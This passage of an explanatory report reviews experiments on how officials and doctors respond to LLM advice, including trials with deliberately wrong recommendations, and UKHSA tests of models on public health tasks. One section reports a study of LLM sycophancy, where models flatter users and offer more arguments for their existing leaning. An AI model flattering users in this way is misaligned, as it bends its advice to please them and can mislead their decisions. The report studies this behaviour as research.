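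Workers with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors, while sceptics were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues call attitudes to AI the strongest predictor of performance and recommend measuring them. However, they had attitude scores for fewer than half the workers, and the scored part of the task favoured sceptics because four of its seven figures were wrong. Sceptics would have much less of an advantage with a planning tool that is wrong in one case out of twenty, so it would be a mistake to use this evidence to select officers who are sceptical of AI.

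A small bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, perhaps because many workers didn't notice the early errors.

### Flattering advice and the wrong reasons

Sometimes the LLM adapts to the official through sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and support what they already think. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether sycophancy distorts choices. Each of the 1,500 participants completed ten of 30 tasks, which included forecasting the stock market, sharing money and supporting or opposing public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without help, chatted with an ordinary LLM or chatted with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

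Chatting with the ordinary LLM brought people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, even though it offered 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82% expected the chats to push people further in the direction they already favoured. Extra sycophancy made people converge less, but even the most sycophantic chats did not push people further apart than having no chat at all.

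Conlon and Schwardmann think the LLM's useful information outweighed its flattery. Consistent with this, chatting with the ordinary LLM raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with right answers. So an officer who tells an LLM that she is inclined to refuse may get a one-sided reply and still learn something that changes her mind. Leaving her view out of the prompt is still safer, as the trial by Everett and colleagues suggested.

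Greater agreement between people isn't always an improvement, because disagreement can show a manager that a policy is unclear. If two officers consult the same LLM before judging whether a dormer window is too bulky, they may agree, and their manager may never find out about the problem with the policy.

An official can also agree with a recommendation without noticing that its reasons are poor. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* separately studied how people respond to an adviser's decision and to its reasons. The researchers measured 121 people's values and showed them advice from three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For someone who put family first, one adviser recommended declining the promotion but argued that this would leave her free for a bigger offer later. Another recommended taking it because the money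 would help her care for her children. The third matched her values in both its decision and its reasons.

Participants most often wanted to consult the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision. They chose it 40% of the time, about ten percentage points more often than the adviser that shared their decision but not their reasons. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that people don't only look for agreement. But when they imagined using the advisers for new tasks, their preferences shifted towards the one that agreed with them on everything. The share who wanted no adviser rose from 12% for a consultation to 38% when the AI would act for them.

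The study counted reasons as "wrong" only because they clashed with a person's values, and it measured whom people would ask for advice, not whose advice they followed. The difference between a correct recommendation and correct reasons still matters in planning, where an officer's report has to give reasons. An LLM might correctly recommend refusing an extension but rely on a policy for listed buildings when the house isn't listed. An officer who already wanted to refuse may not check the reasoning. The council would then have a poor defence on appeal, and the same error could lead it to refuse an acceptable extension next door.

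### Serving officials

Most participants in these experiments were students, online workers or members of the public. The Dutch civil servants were the main exception, and their advice came from a simple prediction. There seem to be very few experiments from 2025 or 2026, if any, in which serving officials received LLM advice on the kind of decision they make at work.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) comes a little closer to studying experienced public officials. It compares automation bias and algorithm aversion among the general public and at the United States Military Academy, which trains army officers. But trainee officers have not yet spent years making decisions for which the public holds them responsible.

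*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied real decisions by American staff who use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Staff were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They had information about each call that the score left out, as a planning officer does after a site visit. The paper also cites research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance, while accountability to others reduced it. Planning officers have to answer to councillors and residents, but heavy caseloads may also put them under time pressure.

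The best evidence on how professionals respond to LLM advice comes from medicine, where researchers have deliberately given doctors wrong recommendations.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

One way to reduce over-reliance is cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept the advice. A system might have an officer record her own decision before it shows the LLM's, make her wait for the recommendation, or show it only if she asks. The aim is to interrupt the habit of reading the answer first and then looking for reasons to agree.

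*To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment cited in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024), found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on AI more than showing people explanations. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A department that chooses software by asking officers which version they prefer could therefore pick the one that reduces over-reliance least.

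Reducing over-reliance doesn't necessarily improve decisions. Deciding first brought doctors no clear gain in the trial by Everett and colleagues, and the results from the review condition may explain why. Suppose that deciding first raises the share of errors an officer catches from 30% to 50%, but also raises the share of correct recommendations she wrongly changes from 2% to 5%. If the LLM is right 80% of the time, then in 1,000 cases she corrects 40 more errors and introduces 24 more. If it is right 90% of the time, she corrects 20 more and introduces 27 more, so deciding first makes her decisions slightly worse overall.

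The extra time needed depends on how much thought the council asks for. Ten more minutes on each of England's roughly 245,000 householder applications would take about 41,000 hours a year. That averages about 129 hours for each of the 317 councils, roughly half the time the government expects Extract to save the average council. Ten minutes may be enough to look at the drawings and record a decision with one reason, but not for a site visit.

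People may also avoid extra steps. In part of Liu and Sinchaisri's game, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's recommendation. With a four-character code and a ten-second limit, they saw it in 51% of rounds. With ten characters and eight seconds, this fell to 20%, partly because many people tried and ran out of time. Twenty of the 69 participants never saw it in these rounds. The codes got harder during the game, so tiredness may explain some of the decline. Still, if a small obstacle can discourage people from reading advice, it can also discourage them from opening the original drawings. A council that wants officers to think first should put the obstacle in front of the recommendation and make the evidence easy to reach.

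Even a compulsory first decision can become a formality. If nine applications in ten deserve approval, an officer can type "approve" every time and usually be right without examining any of them. Asking her to name the most important fact in the drawings would make it harder to skip the examination. The council could also ask for a first decision only on difficult cases and a random sample of the rest, which would take less work and still show how officers decide without the LLM.

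### How public-sector workers already use AI

Such safeguards only work if recommendations arrive through a system the employer controls, and many public-sector workers have found their own AI tools. In March 2025, Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues surveyed 3,362 public-sector workers in the UK, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries for *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026). Use of generative AI has probably grown since then.

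Across the sample, 68% of respondents had used generative AI at work. In the UK, 55% had, up from 22% in a 2023 survey, but only 36% of UK respondents said their organisation had adopted AI. The gap was widest in the EU, where 65% had used generative AI at work and 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. The participants came from an online research panel, so they may be keener on technology than their colleagues.

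Frontline staff, who make up 63% of the sample, used generative AI at least as much as other staff but knew less about the rules. Esnaashari and colleagues don't report what percentage of frontline staff knew the guidelines, but awareness was low overall. Only 8% of UK respondents had heard of the Generative AI Framework for HM Government, which came out more than a year before the survey. Even that figure may be too high, since 9% of American respondents also said they knew the framework, and they seem unlikely to know it better than UK respondents. In every profession except technology, more than half of respondents knew none of the listed guidelines.

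Someone can follow sensible rules without knowing the name of a national framework, especially if her council has its own policy. Nearly half of the UK respondents worked in local government and may have had little reason to read a document written for HM Government. But 65% of UK respondents said there wasn't enough guidance, so local policies don't seem to have provided enough either.

More than 70% of users wrote emails with AI, and over half used it to write or review reports. Direct work with the public was the least common use. The survey had no questions about how often people requested or followed recommendations. Nearly 80% of users said AI made them more productive, but about 30% said others also expected more of them as a result, which could leave less time for checking its output.

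Esnaashari and colleagues think that staff without an approved tool are probably using consumer chatbots. A planning officer might paste forty neighbours' comments into one, ask whether she should approve the house and then write the report herself. The council couldn't count whether she accepted or overrode the chatbot's recommendation, because nothing in the file would show that it had made one.

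## Trials in which doctors were given wrong recommendations

To find out whether experts catch an LLM's mistakes, researchers need cases where the right answer is clear. Medicine has many, because a biopsy can show whether a lump was cancer, and specialists can usually agree on the diagnosis in a written case. Researchers can therefore change a correct recommendation into a wrong one, show each version to a different group of doctors and compare their answers. When researchers leave the model's output unchanged, as Goh and colleagues did, doctors see only the mistakes the model happens to make, which may be too few to study.

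It is harder to plant errors in planning reports than in medical recommendations. A researcher could remove any mention of a listed building from a draft report and count how many officers noticed. But if the researcher changed "too bulky" to "acceptable", some competent officers would agree with the altered version.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Researchers were planting errors in this way before doctors began to use LLMs. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of scans that the radiologists rated correctly.

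| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that monitored its staff only while the system was working well would have seen no sign of how badly they would do when it failed.

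In a smaller study of errors of omission, ten breast-screening readers from the National Health Service examined 60 sets of scans with and without an AI system that marked suspicious areas. Among the cancers the system failed to mark, readers found a median of 71% without the system and 39% with it. The test included far more errors than normal screening would, but it suggests that readers may treat the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong.

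Doctors can also rely too much on other people. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc likewise found no extra deference to an algorithm in their Dutch experiments.

### Doctors trained to use ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan ran in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on using LLMs, which covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

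Each doctor had 75 minutes for six written cases. They could use the usual reference sources and consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o for each case. Half the doctors got the model's recommendations unchanged, and the other half got a set in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

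The scoring covered reasoning as well as the final answer. According to the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors named three possible diagnoses for each case and the findings for and against them. They then chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Each plausible diagnosis earned one point, and the other answers earned one or two, depending on their quality. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group a doctor was in.

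Doctors who received unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some wrong ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For choosing the most likely diagnosis, it was 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

These averages probably understate the harm from each wrong recommendation, since only three of the six cases contained planted errors. If doctors in both groups did equally well on the other three, a rough estimate of the loss on the cases with errors is 28 points. If the 30% who never consulted ChatGPT also lost nothing, the estimate for those who did rises to about 40 points.

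Some of this loss comes from losing useful advice rather than from automation bias. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* describes the comparison group in the Lahore trial (Qazi, 2026) as unassisted, but those doctors had ChatGPT's unchanged recommendations. Suppose a doctor would score 75% alone, 88% with good advice and 60% with bad advice. Of the 28-point gap between good and bad advice, 13 points come from losing useful help and 15 from the bad advice making her worse than she would have been alone. The trial had no unaided group, so its results can't separate the two effects.

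The trial also can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Qazi describes an earlier trial in which training in AI use raised doctors' diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points. So training may be well worth having, but departments still need to check whether trained staff catch errors.

### Which doctors resist wrong advice

In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong recommendations did less damage to the judgments of more experienced radiologists, but still a lot. Experience gave almost complete protection in a more recent study, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with a line stating the AI's estimate of the risk of cancer. In some versions this estimate was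 deliberately wrong, typically by about 41 percentage points.

Trainees in their first three years recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy, in 77.3% of cases with accurate estimates and 45.3% with misleading ones. For cancers, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The accuracy of trainees in their fourth and fifth years barely changed, from 90.7% with accurate estimates to 89.3% with misleading ones. Each group had only ten trainees, so the exact figures are uncertain.

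The different tasks may explain why these senior trainees resisted wrong advice better than Dratsch's very experienced radiologists. The trainees read a written description of the scan, so they could compare a risk of 10% with a sentence describing an irregular mass. Dratsch's radiologists had to interpret the image themselves, and a wrong suggestion may have changed what they thought they saw.

Less experienced doctors may also gain the most from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, an LLM's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the gain. Similarly, a planning department's newest officers might improve the most when they use an LLM and be the most likely to accept its mistakes.

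### Showing doctors how confident the model is

The Lahore team proposes giving doctors a reason to be more careful with some recommendations than with others. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes the trial of this remedy. As before, trained doctors work through six cases, and the recommendations in three of them contain deliberate errors. ChatGPT-5.1 generated the recommendations in advance so that every doctor sees the same text.

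Half the doctors see the recommendation alone. The others first see how accurate ChatGPT usually is on standard medical test questions, then see the recommendation with a colour beside it. The colour is based on the average confidence of three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) that the recommendation is right. It is red if that average is lower than ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only if it is 100%.

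A doctor who reads that the model is right 85% of the time should expect an error in about one case in seven, but she can't tell from this figure which recommendations are wrong. The accuracy figure may therefore make her more doubtful of correct and wrong recommendations alike. The colour is meant to direct her attention to particular cases, so it could help her reject more wrong recommendations without rejecting more correct ones.

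Suppose ChatGPT is right in 85 of 100 cases, and red appears on 12 of the 15 wrong recommendations and 10 of the 85 correct ones. A doctor who rejected every red recommendation would reject 10 correct answers to avoid 12 wrong ones, and she would still have to find the right diagnosis in those 12 cases. She would do better to treat red as a reason to look again. The three remaining errors would be orange or green, and she might check them less carefully than she would without the colours.

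In the study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, early trainees followed misleading risk estimates often enough to make the wrong decision on about half of the cancers. Those estimates described the patient's risk of cancer, not the model's confidence, but a green light signalling confidence in a wrong recommendation could mislead a junior doctor in the same way.

The Lahore design may also make the signal look better than it would be in practice. The researchers insert the errors, so three LLMs that can identify the correct diagnosis have a good chance of detecting them. In ordinary use, a wrong recommendation comes from the model's own error. GPT-5.1 would be rating its own answer, and the other models may make the same error, so the signal could be least reliable on the mistakes doctors most need to catch.

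Whether a remedy helps also depends on how many recommendations are wrong. By the review condition, when half are wrong, a remedy helps if it increases the share of wrong recommendations that doctors correct by more than it increases the share of right ones they spoil. When 5% are wrong, the first increase must be more than 19 times the second. A remedy that just made doctors suspicious of everything could therefore raise their scores in the trial and lower them in a clinic where fewer recommendations are wrong. The registration lists a planned enrollment of 50 doctors but gives no results. To judge the remedy, a hospital would need to know its effects on right and wrong recommendations separately.

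### Explanations

LLMs can also give reasons for their recommendations, which should in theory help doctors spot mistakes. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real cases from scans and a short description. One group worked alone, while the others saw GPT-4's output, including any errors, in one of three formats.

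| Format of the output | How often GPT-4 was right | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses, with short reasons | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 80.0% (first on the list) |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

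Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly larger than chance would explain. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. But radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation. GPT-4 was also right more often when it gave step-by-step reasoning, so some of the gain may have come from better advice. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the advantage disappeared, although it remained in another analysis that adjusted for whether the model was correct.

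The result for the ranked list is more worrying because a list of possibilities seems to encourage thought. A wrong diagnosis at the top may seem more trustworthy when four rejected alternatives are listed below it. But the model made different errors in each format, so the list may have been wrong on harder cases, where radiologists would have made the same mistake without the model.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations that thirteen Spanish family doctors held with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if they saw the suggestion and 38.8% if they didn't. The 17-point difference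 could be due to chance, but the 38.8% shows that agreeing with a wrong recommendation isn't always a result of having read it.

In other studies, explanations haven't protected doctors much from wrong recommendations. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased AI system with explanations lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. Accuracy with the biased system was 63.9% with explanations and 61.7% without them, a difference that could be due to chance, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

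The effect of a wrong recommendation depends partly on who receives it. Orson Xu and colleagues gave nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, an AI tool for diagnosing skin conditions. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that an LLM's explanations raised the public's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Experienced doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred more to the AI.

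However, even the doctors in that study deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own view, especially if the answer came with an LLM's explanation. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the order made no clear difference to accuracy, but the model was more accurate than the doctors. Having doctors answer first, a form of cognitive forcing, matters most when the model is wrong.

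### A chatbot in real consultations

By contrast, researchers found no sign that doctors were copying an LLM in real consultations in China. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals. Two-thirds of the patients first talked to PreA, a chatbot built on a small version of GPT-4. It asked about their symptoms and wrote the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. For the other patients, the specialist received only their age and sex.

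Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each PreA report. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot alone and 4.4 minutes for patients who hadn't used it. Patients who used PreA also found it easier to communicate with the doctor.

Tao and colleagues looked for automation bias by testing whether a classifier could predict from a doctor's notes if the patient had used the chatbot PreA. It did little better than guessing. They also found no clear differences between the notes for patients who had used PreA and those who hadn't in medical history, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment. They call these results compelling evidence that doctors didn't directly adopt the chatbot's output.

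The doctors' notes are limited evidence of whether PreA influenced their diagnoses. A doctor who reads "probable gastritis" in a report, believes it and writes "gastritis" leaves no record of where the idea came from. The same specialists also saw patients from every group, so anything they learned from the reports could have affected their notes on patients who hadn't used PreA. Many doctors do seem to have used the suggestions. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found PreA useful for making decisions, and 63 of those named its preliminary diagnoses as one of its most valuable features.

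The doctors' notes matched the report's diagnosis in 66.7% of cases, and on each point compared they disagreed with the reports in at most 5.7% of cases. In the rest, the doctor had left that part of the notes blank. So when doctors wrote down a diagnosis, it agreed with PreA's more than 90% of the time. The reports may have been nearly always right, or doctors may have accepted them too readily. The trial can't show which, because no errors were planted in the reports.

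### Why the clinic and the laboratory differ

The two kinds of trial measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. The Lahore trial shows what happens when a recommendation is wrong, while the PreA trial shows that an LLM can save time without visibly changing doctors' notes. Repeating the Lahore trial in a clinic would be unethical because it would mean giving doctors wrong advice about real patients. Researchers could instead wait until later tests confirm the diagnoses, find the cases in which PreA was wrong, and see what the doctors did.

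The trials also planted errors much more often than they should occur in a tool that a hospital decides to use. If each wrong recommendation causes a loss of 28 points, a rough estimate from Lahore, the average loss is 14 points when half the recommendations are wrong but only 1.4 when one in twenty is. This strengthens the case for deferring. The Spanish doctors in the simulated consultations more often had the right diagnosis among their answers when they could see the assistant's suggestions (74.6% compared with 62.3%), even though some suggestions were wrong. The paper lists the company that makes the assistant among its affiliations, and an employee of that company may have an interest in the result, but the researchers published their data and the assessors didn't know which doctors had seen the suggestions.

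Trials that give doctors wrong recommendations also provide little evidence about the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice. Medical Economics cites research that found algorithm aversion in roughly 75% of studies on the topic, with the strongest effect among highly trained experts.

Errors may be harder to catch when they are rare. Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists ten correct suggestions to establish trust, but a planning officer might see fifty good recommendations in a row. If she then stops opening the drawings, she will get fewer wrong recommendations than the radiologists did but miss a larger share of them. Newer models should make fewer mistakes than the old ones used in all these trials, which makes this problem more important.

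Doctors in a clinic can also learn things that aren't in the recommendation. If PreA suggests migraine, the specialist can ask when the headaches began and examine the patient. Doctors in the Lahore trial had only the written case. But talking to a patient may not be enough. The Spanish doctors could question their simulated patients and still seemed more likely to give a wrong diagnosis after seeing it on the screen.

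Doctors may take more care in a real consultation than with a fictional case, because a mistake can hurt someone. But the specialists in China had about three minutes per patient, while the doctors in Lahore had more than twelve minutes per case. Fear of blame may also lead doctors to defer to AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that researchers found such doctors could be at greater risk of losing a malpractice suit.

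### What carries over to planning and public health

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports from earlier research that people defer more to recommendations that are hard to check. This is the finding most likely to carry over to planning and public health. A planning officer can measure the distance between two windows in a minute, but a health official can't quickly check a forecast that a region will need 400 more nurses in 2035. If officials behave like doctors, the health official will rely more on an LLM's forecast than the planning officer does on an LLM's measurement, although the forecast is much more likely to be wrong.

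Experience may protect planners and public health officials from wrong recommendations less than it protects doctors. A radiologist can learn from biopsy results that she misread a scan, but planning officers rarely get such feedback. Years of decisions without it could make an officer more confident but not much better at spotting a bad recommendation. This is an inference from how the jobs differ, and nobody seems to have tested it by giving planners deliberately wrong recommendations.

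Feedback doesn't guarantee that people will notice errors either. Khusainov's (2026) Russian-language article *Doctors kept trusting mistaken AI prompts despite data on recovery* describes two online experiments that Vinas, Blanco and Matute ran with 223 doctors. The doctors imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI system told them which patients were more likely to respond, and after each decision they learned whether the patient had recovered. They often kept following the system's wrong classifications despite these results. In one experiment, they failed to notice that the drug didn't work at all. A public health official who gets one ambiguous result two years after a decision has much less chance of noticing an error.

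The Lahore confidence signals would be hard to copy in planning. They start with the model's usual accuracy, which the June announcements about England's planning tool didn't include. A council could measure accuracy on factual questions, such as whether a house is in a conservation area, and add a warning to the types of question the tool often gets wrong. It couldn't do this for matters of judgement, such as whether an extension is too bulky. If three LLMs all rated an extension acceptable with high confidence, the officer would learn only that the models agreed.

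When one decision covers a whole population, a mistake can also affect everyone at once. Suppose an LLM is wrong 5% of the time and people follow half of its wrong recommendations. If a thousand doctors each use it for one patient, about 25 patients will get the wrong treatment, and colleagues may notice some of the mistakes. If one agency uses it to decide who among a thousand people gets a vaccine first, there is a 2.5% chance that the agency follows a wrong recommendation, which would affect all of them. The expected number of people affected is the same, but the agency can't compare its results with those of people treated differently, which might have revealed the mistake in time.

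The agency can justify checking much more carefully, though. The specialists in China spent 15 seconds reading a report that affected one patient. If five officials spent two full weeks checking a recommendation that affected a million people, they would spend little more than a second per person, although they may not have two weeks in an outbreak.

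## Language models in public health agencies and emergencies

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which protects the country from infectious diseases and other health hazards, has tested LLMs on the kinds of work it does. Much of this work comes long before a decision. For example, someone has to sort thousands of written reports before an official can see that cases are rising, and an LLM can do this much faster than a person.

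### Sorting reports

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Public Health Classification and Extraction Tasks*, Harris, Laurence and colleagues (2024) tested eleven open-weight models on 16 tasks. Those models are now old, but the differences in their results across tasks are still useful.

| Task | Best open-weight model's score |
|---|---|
| Spot news headlines about bird flu | 97% |
| Match UKHSA guidance to its topic | 96% |
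| Tell whether a restaurant review describes a stomach illness | 94% |
| Work out a patient's country of birth from an unclear form entry | 93% |
| Tell whether a sentence claims a cause or only a correlation | 62% |
| Classify a person's contact with an mpox case | 53% |
| List the drugs involved in a reported side effect | 36% |

For all but the last task, the score is the percentage of right answers. The drug score combines the share of the drugs that the model found with the share of its answers that were right. It may be a little harsh, because the wording had to match exactly and models often copied too much or too little text.

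The mpox task shows a difficulty that is likely to recur in any new outbreak. Experts wrote the rules for classifying contacts specifically for the 2022 outbreak, so the models had to apply unfamiliar definitions to fictional questionnaire answers modelled on real ones. Harris reports in *LLMs in Public Health* that the best score rose to nearly 80% when the prompt included ten worked examples, which an epidemiologist could probably write in an afternoon. Even so, a model that is right 80% of the time would misclassify 200 of every 1,000 contacts, and the agency might not offer a vaccine to some people who need one.

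UKHSA experts manually identify the birthplace on thousands of records a year to decide who needs tuberculosis screening. Harris says the agency is working on deploying a model to help. It is also developing a tool that compares draft guidance with existing guidance and flags possible conflicts.

### How a sorting error reaches the official

Only about 10% of people with a stomach illness see a doctor, so restaurant reviews could reveal outbreaks that official figures miss. Suppose an agency collects 10,000 reviews a month containing words such as "sick", and 1,000 of them describe a real illness. A model that classifies 94% of each kind correctly would flag 940 of the real illnesses and 540 of the other reviews. The agency's dashboard would show 1,480 illnesses, 48% more than the real number.

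The agency can correct for this if it knows the error rates:

real illnesses = (flagged − 0.06 × 10,000) ÷ (0.94 − 0.06) = 1,000

Without the correction, the trend is misleading too. If real illness doubled to 2,000, the dashboard figure would rise by only 59%, to 2,360.

Now suppose illness stays the same but the agency switches to a better model, which is right 97% of the time. It flags 970 real cases and 270 false ones, 1,240 in total. The dashboard shows a 16% fall in flagged cases. An epidemiologist puts the fall in her weekly report, and a minister reads it and decides that extra restaurant inspections can wait. Both may have thought carefully about the number, but neither had a reason to read the reviews.

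The agency could avoid the false fall by running both models on the same month of reviews. Staff could also read a random sample every month, including reviews the model rejected, because the illnesses it missed can only be found there. A sample would still be unlikely to catch a rare illness. Botulism can cause blurred vision, and a review that described this without using the word "sick" would not be among the 10,000 reviews.

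### Questions about official guidance

UKHSA later tested how accurately models answer questions about the government's public health guidance. For *Healthy LLMs?*, Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) used an LLM to write more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions from 687 official documents, then tested 24 models without letting them search. The best three, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o1, scored over 90%. People who weren't public health specialists scored 88% with a search engine and about two minutes per question.

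Models did much worse when they had to answer in their own words, as they would for an official who types in a question. The best model, o1, gave answers consistent with the guidance 74% of the time, and GPT-4.5 fell from about 92% to 59%. The human participants didn't take this version, so we don't know whether they would also have done worse. Another LLM marked the answers, though three alternative markers largely agreed with it.

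In most of the errors, the model left out or contradicted part of the guidance, and o1's errors were often about timing. For example, UK guidance keeps children with diarrhoea or vomiting away from nursery until 48 hours after the last episode. An answer of 24 hours would sound just as plausible, but children would return a day early. Harris notes that models may also confuse UK advice with another country's, and that 31% of the documents had changed at least partly in 2024.

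Models answered questions about guidance for the public most accurately. On the free-text questions, o1 scored 86% on guidance for the public and 70% on guidance for professionals, so health officials would have got less accurate answers than parents. Newer models with access to the current documents should do much better on both. An agency can easily test this because it wrote the guidance and knows the right answers.

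### When the decision-maker can't judge the advice

In an emergency, the final decision often moves from health experts to an elected official. A US governor, for example, can declare an emergency, move money and suspend regulations, none of which an epidemiologist can do. *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making* (Campbell, 2026) discusses how AI could support such officials. It is a viewpoint in *JMIR Public Health and Surveillance*, based on a search of research and US policy documents. It contains no experiment, so it can't show whether AI improves officials' decisions.

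Campbell divides the use of AI into six phases: defining the problem, building and validating the model, fitting it into existing work, using it in an emergency, monitoring it, and reviewing it afterwards. Staff would agree before the emergency on how to validate and override the AI's recommendations. Campbell concludes that AI should only support decisions and that officials must keep final authority.

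In a hypothetical case, a state health department uses a model to predict how many hospital beds the state will need two to four weeks ahead during the flu season. Epidemiologists review each forecast before the governor's office sees it. Midway through the season, a more severe strain appears, and the model underestimates demand because its training data came from milder years. The reviewers notice within 48 hours, adjust the forecast by hand and warn the decision-makers.

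The case is invented, so the 48 hours is only a hope. It would also be a fairly long time in a growing epidemic. If admissions were doubling every week, they would rise by 22% in two days. More importantly, the epidemiologists caught the error, not the governor, and they had other data to compare with the forecast.

A governor without expert help would have little chance of spotting a bad assumption about how a virus spreads. She may have a few hours, no training in epidemiology and a page of confident prose recommending that she close the schools. Even doctors often follow wrong advice in their own field. Keeping her "in the loop" would make her responsible for the decision without giving her any way to check it.

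Long experience in public health doesn't guarantee that someone can evaluate an LLM. For *It's a conversation, not a quiz*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) held focus groups on the risks of LLMs in the United States. A public health director with 30 years' experience told them she wouldn't know enough to ask the right questions about the technology or evaluate its impact.

### Separating the probability from the decision

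The governor's task becomes more manageable if someone separates what is likely to happen from what she should do about it. Suppose acting against a possible outbreak costs 1 unit, whether or not the outbreak is real, and prevents a loss of L units if it is. With a probability p of an outbreak, waiting has an expected cost of p × L. She should therefore act when

p × L > 1, which means p > 1/L

Say the model estimates p at 0.2. If L is 10, waiting has an expected loss of 2, so she should act. If L is 4, waiting has an expected loss of 0.8 on the same evidence, so she should wait.

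If a model outputs only "act", its recommendation therefore depends on a value of L that she didn't choose. That value weighs deaths prevented against lost schooling and closed businesses, perhaps without anyone having typed it in, and she can't tell from the output whether she agrees with it. A better output would give the probability, the likely effects of acting and of waiting, and the value of L at which the recommendation changes, which is 5 when p = 0.2.

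The loss, L, is uncertain, and a measure rarely prevents all of it. If closing schools would prevent only half of a loss of 10, the effective L is 5 and the two options are equal. The people burdened by a measure may also differ from those who benefit, and a single number doesn't show this. The calculation can't settle these questions, but it helps the governor identify which ones she must judge herself.

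It also suggests who should judge what. Epidemiologists should check p and the estimated effects, because they can compare the forecast with laboratory results and calls from hospitals. The elected official should decide how much each kind of harm matters, ideally before the emergency, when there is time to consult and to explain the choice in public. People who have tested the model on past outbreaks should judge whether it deserves any trust, which takes more than an afternoon to do well.

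The threshold also saves the epidemiologists time. If L is 10, they don't need to determine whether the probability is 0.2 or 0.3, because the governor should act either way. They only need to judge whether it could plausibly be below 0.1.

### How good the forecasts are

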